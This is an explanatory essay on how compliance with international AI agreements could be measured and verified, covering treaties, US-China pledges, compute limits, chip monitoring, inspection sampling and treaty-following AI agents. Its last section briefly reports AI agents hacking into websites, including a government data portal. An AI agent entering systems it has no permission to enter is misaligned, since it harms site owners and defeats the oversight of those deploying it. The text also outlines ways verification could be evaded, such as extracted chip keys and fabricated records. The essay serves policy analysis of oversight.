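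In September 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature. Its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The legal journal eucrim reports that the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the first, by the European Union, on 15 May 2026. In October the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states, since the EU is not a member of the Council.

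The convention therefore has no compliance rate yet. Its signatories have only the general duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on the work of the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reports that he calls this "expressive hard law". Governments gain some reputation by signing but do not yet have to change anything at home.

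If the convention enters into force, a Conference of the Parties will interpret it and monitor how states carry it out, but it will not be a court and will have no power to punish anyone. Each party also chooses how to deal with private companies. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures", so two states could treat the same conduct by the same company differently and both comply. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) predicts that the exemptions for most private-sector activity will limit the convention's effectiveness.

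The United States and China have made political promises to each other, some only orally. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments later set the next session for 27 November (Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*).

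Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will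 work.

Compliance with the promise about military operations would be very hard to measure. Each side keeps the promise on any day it starts no operation, and nobody has defined a "major" operation. If an operation began, the evidence of who made which decisions would be inside a command centre that the other side could not enter.

Companies have made more countable promises. In September 2026 six firms signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. It is a domestic arrangement, but it has since acquired deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists what the White House said the companies had agreed to on 3 December:

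- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
- announce a process for controls on their models by the same date;
- have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027;
- "aim to have" an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

Compliance would be scored out of 24, since six companies have four milestones each, or out of 30 if the team and the auditor count separately. A company whose committee fails to meet on time may still have kept its promise, because it promised only to aim for that. Even a score of 24 out of 24 would be weak evidence that the companies' models stay out of computer systems they have no permission to enter, which is one purpose of the controls. Each company's own board and an auditor the company pays would do the checking.

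A binding agreement between the two leading AI powers may be a long way off. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times article, thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Researchers have still worked out in some detail what such an agreement could require and how others could check compliance.

### Which duties could be counted

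Developers train an AI model by using thousands of specialised chips in data centres to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The total number of arithmetic operations used in a training run is called its computing power, or compute. The most capable models, known as frontier models, have generally needed the most compute, so many proposals would regulate chips and data centres as well as models.

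As with alliances and reporting duties, compliance is easier to count when the text specifies a trigger, a number or a date. Four possible duties differ a good deal in this respect.

| Duty | Unit | Denominator | Evidence | Outside the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop AI safely | None in the text | None | Expert opinion | Anything the experts do not examine |
| Keep each training run under a compute limit | Training run | Runs large enough to come near the limit | Chip records, power use, repeated samples of the work | Secret runs, and gains from better methods |
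| Register large data centres | Data centre | All centres above a stated size | The register, chip sales, satellite images | What happens inside registered centres |
| Report serious incidents | Incident | All incidents that fit the definition | Reports, victims, whistleblowers | Incidents nobody noticed |

Compliance with a duty to develop AI safely would be as hard to count as compliance with the promise of "fair and equitable treatment" in investment treaties, but drafters could make it countable by naming tests. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers must test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Compliance could then be counted by release. If developers released 40 such models and properly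 tested 36 of them first, the compliance rate would be 90 percent.

That rate would measure testing rather than safety. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified technical rule needs a separate analysis of whether it addresses the danger. A model can pass every test in the treaty and still be dangerous. The parties would then have complied with an ineffective rule.

A compute limit has a number in it, but the drafters still have to define a run. If *n* chips each perform *r* operations a second at full speed, and spend a share *u* of that capacity on training for *t* seconds, the compute is

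*C* = *nrut*.

If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days, *C* is about 3.5 × 10²⁵. This is above the 10²⁵ threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, but below the 10²⁶ threshold at which an American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report. The rule also has to specify whether further training of a finished model counts towards the same run. Otherwise two developers could do the same amount of training on the same model, and only the one that counted it all as a single run would be in breach.

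The compliance rate also depends on which training runs are counted. Suppose developers in one country carry out 10,000 training runs in a year, most of them small experiments. Only 20 use more than a tenth of the permitted compute, and two of these exceed the limit. The compliance rate is 99.98 percent across all runs but 90 percent across the large ones. The second figure is more useful because it excludes runs too small to risk breaking the rule, such as a student's experiment on a single chip.

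Registering data centres looks like the simplest of these duties. The compliance rate is the number of registered sites divided by the number that should be registered, which includes sites that nobody registered. Chip sales can help to estimate how many of those there are. If manufacturers have sold a million AI chips to buyers in a country, registered sites hold 930,000 and owners have scrapped 20,000, then 50,000 are missing. Those chips could fill ten unregistered sites of 5,000 chips each. With 190 sites on the register, the compliance rate would then be 190 out of 200, or 95 percent. If the missing chips are instead scattered among sites too small to need registration, the rate is 100 percent.

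Measuring compliance with an incident-reporting commitment first requires a definition of an incident. In the Straits Times article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text setting up the US-China channel will define the term, and whether a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash would qualify. A Chinese commentary on the agenda for the November talks, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists similar questions: which incidents the two sides must report, how soon, what information they must share, and what should happen if one does not report.

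A deadline for reporting incidents would make it easy to measure how many reports arrive on time. California's 2025 law on frontier models, for example, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents. But the on-time rate leaves out incidents that nobody reports. If developers report 40 incidents, 30 of them on time, the rate is 75 percent, but if another 60 went unreported, developers reported only 30 percent of all incidents on time.

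A rise in incident reports may mean more incidents or more honest reporting. An incident is not necessarily a breach, and treating every report as an admission of one would discourage governments from reporting. The Straits Times article cites a warning by the researcher Christopher LaRoche that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Frequent use of a channel for reporting such incidents might be a sign that the channel works well.

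### How a rubric produced a score for company promises

Researchers have already tried to calculate a compliance rate for vague promises about AI. In July 2023, seven American companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to have experts test their models before release, protect model weights from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

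In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and her co-authors turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17 percent. Eleven companies scored zero, which implies that the other five averaged about 54 percent.

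A score of zero means the researchers found no public evidence for the items in the rubric, so their rates are best read as measures of publicly demonstrated compliance. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get the same score as one that left its weights unprotected. The study of investment awards avoided this by recording cases without evidence as "unknown". Wang and her co-authors had a reason to be stricter, since they argue that companies making public promises should also disclose how they keep them.

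A rubric's weights also affect the result. A company that satisfies three of four items under one commitment and misses the only item under another scores 60 percent if every item counts equally, but 37.5 percent if both commitments count equally. Both figures are correct, so researchers need to publish the weights with the scores. A treaty body could reduce later arguments by writing its rubric before the duties take effect, when no party knows which version will favour it.

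### Six ways to observe what AI chips are doing

A public rubric is of little use for measuring an activity that a government is trying to hide. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, examined how states could check each other's large-scale AI work, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. They drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and published a working paper in July 2025 that had not yet been formally peer reviewed.

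One paper divides verification into two parts. Inspectors first have to check that a state's declared AI work is what the state claims and follows the rules. They then have to check that there is no undeclared work, either in known data centres or at hidden sites. The paper describes six layers of verification and argues that each, if fully developed, could provide assurance by itself.

| Layer | What it observes | Readiness |
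|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip ran | Some versions are common, but unsolved problems remain and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips, but the devices and the analysis need development |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Similar, and they also need trusted computers to check the declared work |
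| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know and report | Simple, with precedents, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| Interviews | Employees' answers, and contradictions between them | Simple, with precedents, but of uncertain effectiveness |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer systems | States can do this alone, but others find it hard to check |

In the sensor-based approach, the developer declares its training run and hands over records of it. Inspectors repeat selected parts of the run on computers that both sides trust and check whether they get the declared result. Power meters provide an estimate of how much work the whole data centre did. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of it, too little capacity was left for a forbidden run.

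Even if inspectors can account for nearly all of a data centre's chip-hours, the remainder can be large. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain, or about 5 × 10²³ operations at the speed and share in the earlier example. That is about a twentieth of a limit of 10²⁵. But twenty such centres would together have enough unexplained capacity to exceed the limit, so inspectors have to add up the remainders across all of a country's sites.

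Having six layers offers some protection if one fails, but how much depends on whether the layers fail independently. If each independently missed half of all breaches, all six would miss the same breach only 1.6 percent of the time. On the same assumption, a breach at a secret site with old chips and no monitoring equipment would go undetected 12.5 percent of the time, because only the last three layers could detect it. The true figure may be higher, since whistleblowers, interviews and spies all depend on what people know, and a small group of loyal employees could hide a breach from all three. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

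They also acknowledge that the technical layers need substantial research. States could start on the personnel-based layers with relatively little preparation, but determined violators will probably be able to get around the technical ones until that research is done. Researchers still need reliable ways to confirm that a chip matches its published design, for example, and to detect records fabricated to pass the check. Many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested against people trying to defeat them.

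In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. They assume that any cheating would be backed by a state's resources. They consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and ensuring that model tests are authentic.

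To locate chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Alternatively, each chip could reply to signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Inspectors wouldn't need to visit, but the chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

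One recommendation is to track chips through the supply chain rather than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so the count can start at just a few places. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, which makes the size of any single site less informative.

For the second goal, one of their more promising ideas is to limit how fast data can move between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have fast internal connections and very slow external ones. The group could still answer users' questions efficiently, because text takes up little data, but it could not easily join thousands of other chips in a training run. Inspectors would need access to the equipment but not to anyone's code.

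The third goal, authentic testing, requires proof that the model the inspectors tested is the one the developer uses. Some chips can run a program inside a protected area whose contents neither side can read or change, so both governments could agree on the test in advance and learn only the result. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of testing models is still young, so an authentic result may not reveal much about the properties governments care about most.

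Most of the methods researchers have proposed for measuring compliance with an AI agreement need years of research before they can be used. The researchers' main reason for optimism is that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Whether compliance can be measured is therefore largely a political question, because a state has to let inspectors in before they can count anything.

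### What a clean inspection proves

Inspectors will seldom have time to visit every site, so they will have to draw conclusions from a sample. Take an agreement under which states have declared 200 data centres, four of which are in breach. Inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss all four is

(180 × 179 × 178 × 177)/(200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.65,

so the chance of visiting at least one violator is about 35 percent. To raise it to 95 percent they would have to inspect 105 sites, more than half of the total.

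In practice, nobody knows beforehand how many sites are in breach. If inspectors visit 20 of the 200 sites and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident only that no more than 26 sites (13 percent) are in breach. (The standard formula for a very large number of sites gives about 14 percent.) A government could truthfully announce that inspectors had found every site they visited in compliance, even if one site in eight was in breach.

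These figures hold only if an inspection always reveals a breach where one exists. If it does so only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of the four violators falls from 35 percent to about 19 percent. The figures also depend on sites being chosen at random and on no state learning of the choice in time to hide the evidence.

Most importantly, the calculation covers only declared sites. If a state breaks the agreement at an undeclared site, inspecting all 200 declared sites will not reveal it. The count of missing chips addresses that danger, so an agreement would need both methods.

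A large training run takes months, so inspectors who draw a new random sample of 20 sites every month have several chances to visit a violator. Their chance of visiting at least one of the four violators rises to 72 percent over three months and to more than 99 percent over a year, provided the same sites remain in breach. Inspectors can also do better than chance by visiting sites that show signs of a breach, such as unexplained power use. But they should record these visits separately from the random ones, because suspicious sites will have a higher rate of breaches than the rest, and only the random visits allow an estimate for all declared sites.

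If four of 200 sites violate an agreement, 98 percent of sites are in compliance. That rate may not reassure a negotiator if the agreement exists to prevent even one dangerous training run, because a single violator may be enough to defeat its purpose.

### A standing body that issues findings

Somebody has to decide whether inspectors' measurements amount to a breach. The parties could create a permanent organisation for this, as states did for nuclear safeguards. Its findings would be as easy to count as court rulings, and it could also publish the number of inspections, which findings alone do not provide. If it made 60 random inspections, found discrepancies in three and declared a breach in one, readers could see that 95 percent of the inspected sites had no discrepancy and 98 percent had no declared breach. The difference would show how often the organisation had found a discrepancy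 but decided not to declare a breach.

Complainants' choices about which cases to bring and members' votes could distort the record of a body that judges compliance with an AI agreement, as they do the records of international courts and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China might also insist on a veto as a condition of joining. The body could then make findings only against other states, although an agreement on frontier AI would mainly concern those two countries. Its official record would show no violations by either of them, even if they had violated the agreement.

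One remedy would be for inspectors to publish their technical report automatically and for governments to vote only on how to respond. A veto could then block sanctions but not remove the evidence from the record. The parties could also reverse the usual rule and let a finding stand unless a majority votes to reject it, much as the World Trade Organization made the adoption of panel reports almost automatic. Both designs would give researchers better data. They would also make the agreement less attractive to a powerful state that expects to be accused, so negotiators might have to choose between a strong body and a large membership.

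Reaching a finding quickly enough is a harder problem. Suppose a forbidden training run lasts 100 days. Inspectors notice something suspicious on day 30 and need another 30 days to get access and analyse what they find. If the governing board meets every three months, its decision may not come until about day 150, and by then the developer has a finished model that it can copy within hours. The International Atomic Energy Agency's finding against Iran in 2025 came some twenty years after much of the activity behind it. A finding made after training ends can still support a demand for compensation or an end to the work, but it cannot prevent the model from being created.

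The agreement could authorize the inspectors to order a temporary halt, which in this example they could do on day 60. Compliance with such an order would be easy to count, but the International Court of Justice's record with interim orders is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

It may work better to place the duty earlier, for example by requiring developers to declare every large training run 60 days before it starts. An undeclared run would then be a breach as soon as it began, and nobody would have to prove that the finished model was dangerous. Baker and colleagues mention a similar rule, under which a state that refuses to cooperate with verification could be in breach for that reason alone, and others could presume that it was hiding something more serious. Refusals of access would be among the easiest breaches to count because they have dates and leave a public record.

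### Outdated thresholds and exposed secrets

A common objection to fixed limits is that AI changes too quickly for them. Scher and Thiergart list improvements in training methods and in distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would permit a model that would originally have taken 8 × 10²⁵. Every developer could stay within the limit while the agreement achieved less and less. A limit on initial training also doesn't cover later improvements to a model, or extra computing the model does each time it answers a question.

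The usual reply to concerns about outdated limits is that limits can change. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can adjust the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the change binds all parties. An AI agreement could let a technical committee revise its limit every year within a range the parties had accepted. It could also use the limit only to decide which models need testing. An outdated limit would then lead to some unnecessary or missed tests, but it would not determine what was legal.

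These replies seem adequate for compliance, because a researcher can judge each run by the limit that applied when it began. They are less adequate for effectiveness, because somebody has to notice that the limit has become too generous, and a government whose companies benefit from it may vote against a change.

Inspection also risks exposing secrets. A nuclear inspector can count missiles without acquiring one, but anyone who copies an AI model's weights has the model. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, since monitoring that would reassure one state may reveal sensitive information about another. Baker and colleagues add that badly designed verification could hinder innovation and concentrate power among those who run it.

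Inspectors can sometimes check a claim about an AI model without seeing the model itself. A developer can compute a short digital fingerprint of its model and give it to inspectors. The fingerprint reveals practically nothing about the model, but any change to the model would change the fingerprint, so inspectors can later confirm that the model they test is the one the developer declared. They can run the test inside a protected area of a chip and receive only the score. Chemical weapons inspections set an earlier precedent by allowing the host to cover sensitive equipment as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

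But these methods work only if both sides trust the verification equipment. The United States would have to believe that China had not tampered with a chip in a Chinese data centre, and China would have to believe that the chip was not sending its secrets to the United States. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Until it exists, inspectors could check only simpler facts, such as the number of chips, their location and the power they use. These facts reveal much less about a model, but they also leave more uncertainty about whether a state has complied.

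### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building treaty compliance into AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own after receiving instructions in ordinary language. States may come to use very large numbers of these agents for military, economic and intelligence work. A treaty-following agent would generally follow its government's instructions but refuse any action that violated a designated treaty. The article calls a treaty written for this purpose an "AI-guiding treaty".

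The article argues that such agents would allow states to make more credible promises. A government would not have to monitor everything its rival's agents did if it knew that they would refuse forbidden orders. The agents would also be less likely to exploit loopholes, whether or not their government wanted them to. The article covers only agents that states deploy, not private ones, and focuses on new treaties about AI. According to the article, the benefits depend on solving several technical, legal and political problems.

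AI agents that refuse forbidden instructions could also help measure compliance. An agent could record each forbidden instruction and whether it refused, which would supply the denominator for a compliance rate. Most prohibitions lack this denominator. Inspectors could also test the agents with invented orders. If an agent refused all of 3,000 forbidden orders in a random sample, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that it would carry out no more than about one in 1,000 orders of that kind. With a million such orders a year, that would still allow up to about 1,000 breaches, and the estimate would not apply to orders unlike those in the test.

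The larger difficulty is making sure that a state uses only these agents. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and then deploy a different one, or give the forbidden task to human staff. To rule out the first, other states would need to know which models were running on which chips, which would require much the same monitoring that Baker and colleagues describe. The proposal would still require inspectors, but they might have to see less, since they could confirm an agent's identity without reading its instructions.

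It is also uncertain whether anyone can build a sufficiently reliable agent. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research would probably be enough to make current systems follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements, but that this might become extremely difficult with more capable systems. In 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to the Straits Times article. If a leading developer cannot always stop its agents from hacking, a government would be unwise to assume that it can make agents follow a treaty.

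Even a reliable agent would have trouble interpreting a treaty. An agent asked to build a radar under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty would have had to decide how far inland the "periphery" of the country extended. If states train their own agents, each state can give its agents its own reading of the text, and the agents will sincerely report that they have complied. The article considers having agents apply the Vienna Convention's rules on interpretation, or giving a special tribunal the final say on the text's meaning. With a tribunal, both sides' agents could follow one reading, and inspectors could test them against it. But the states would first have to consent to the tribunal and accept that their own agents might refuse an order because of a ruling their government had lost.
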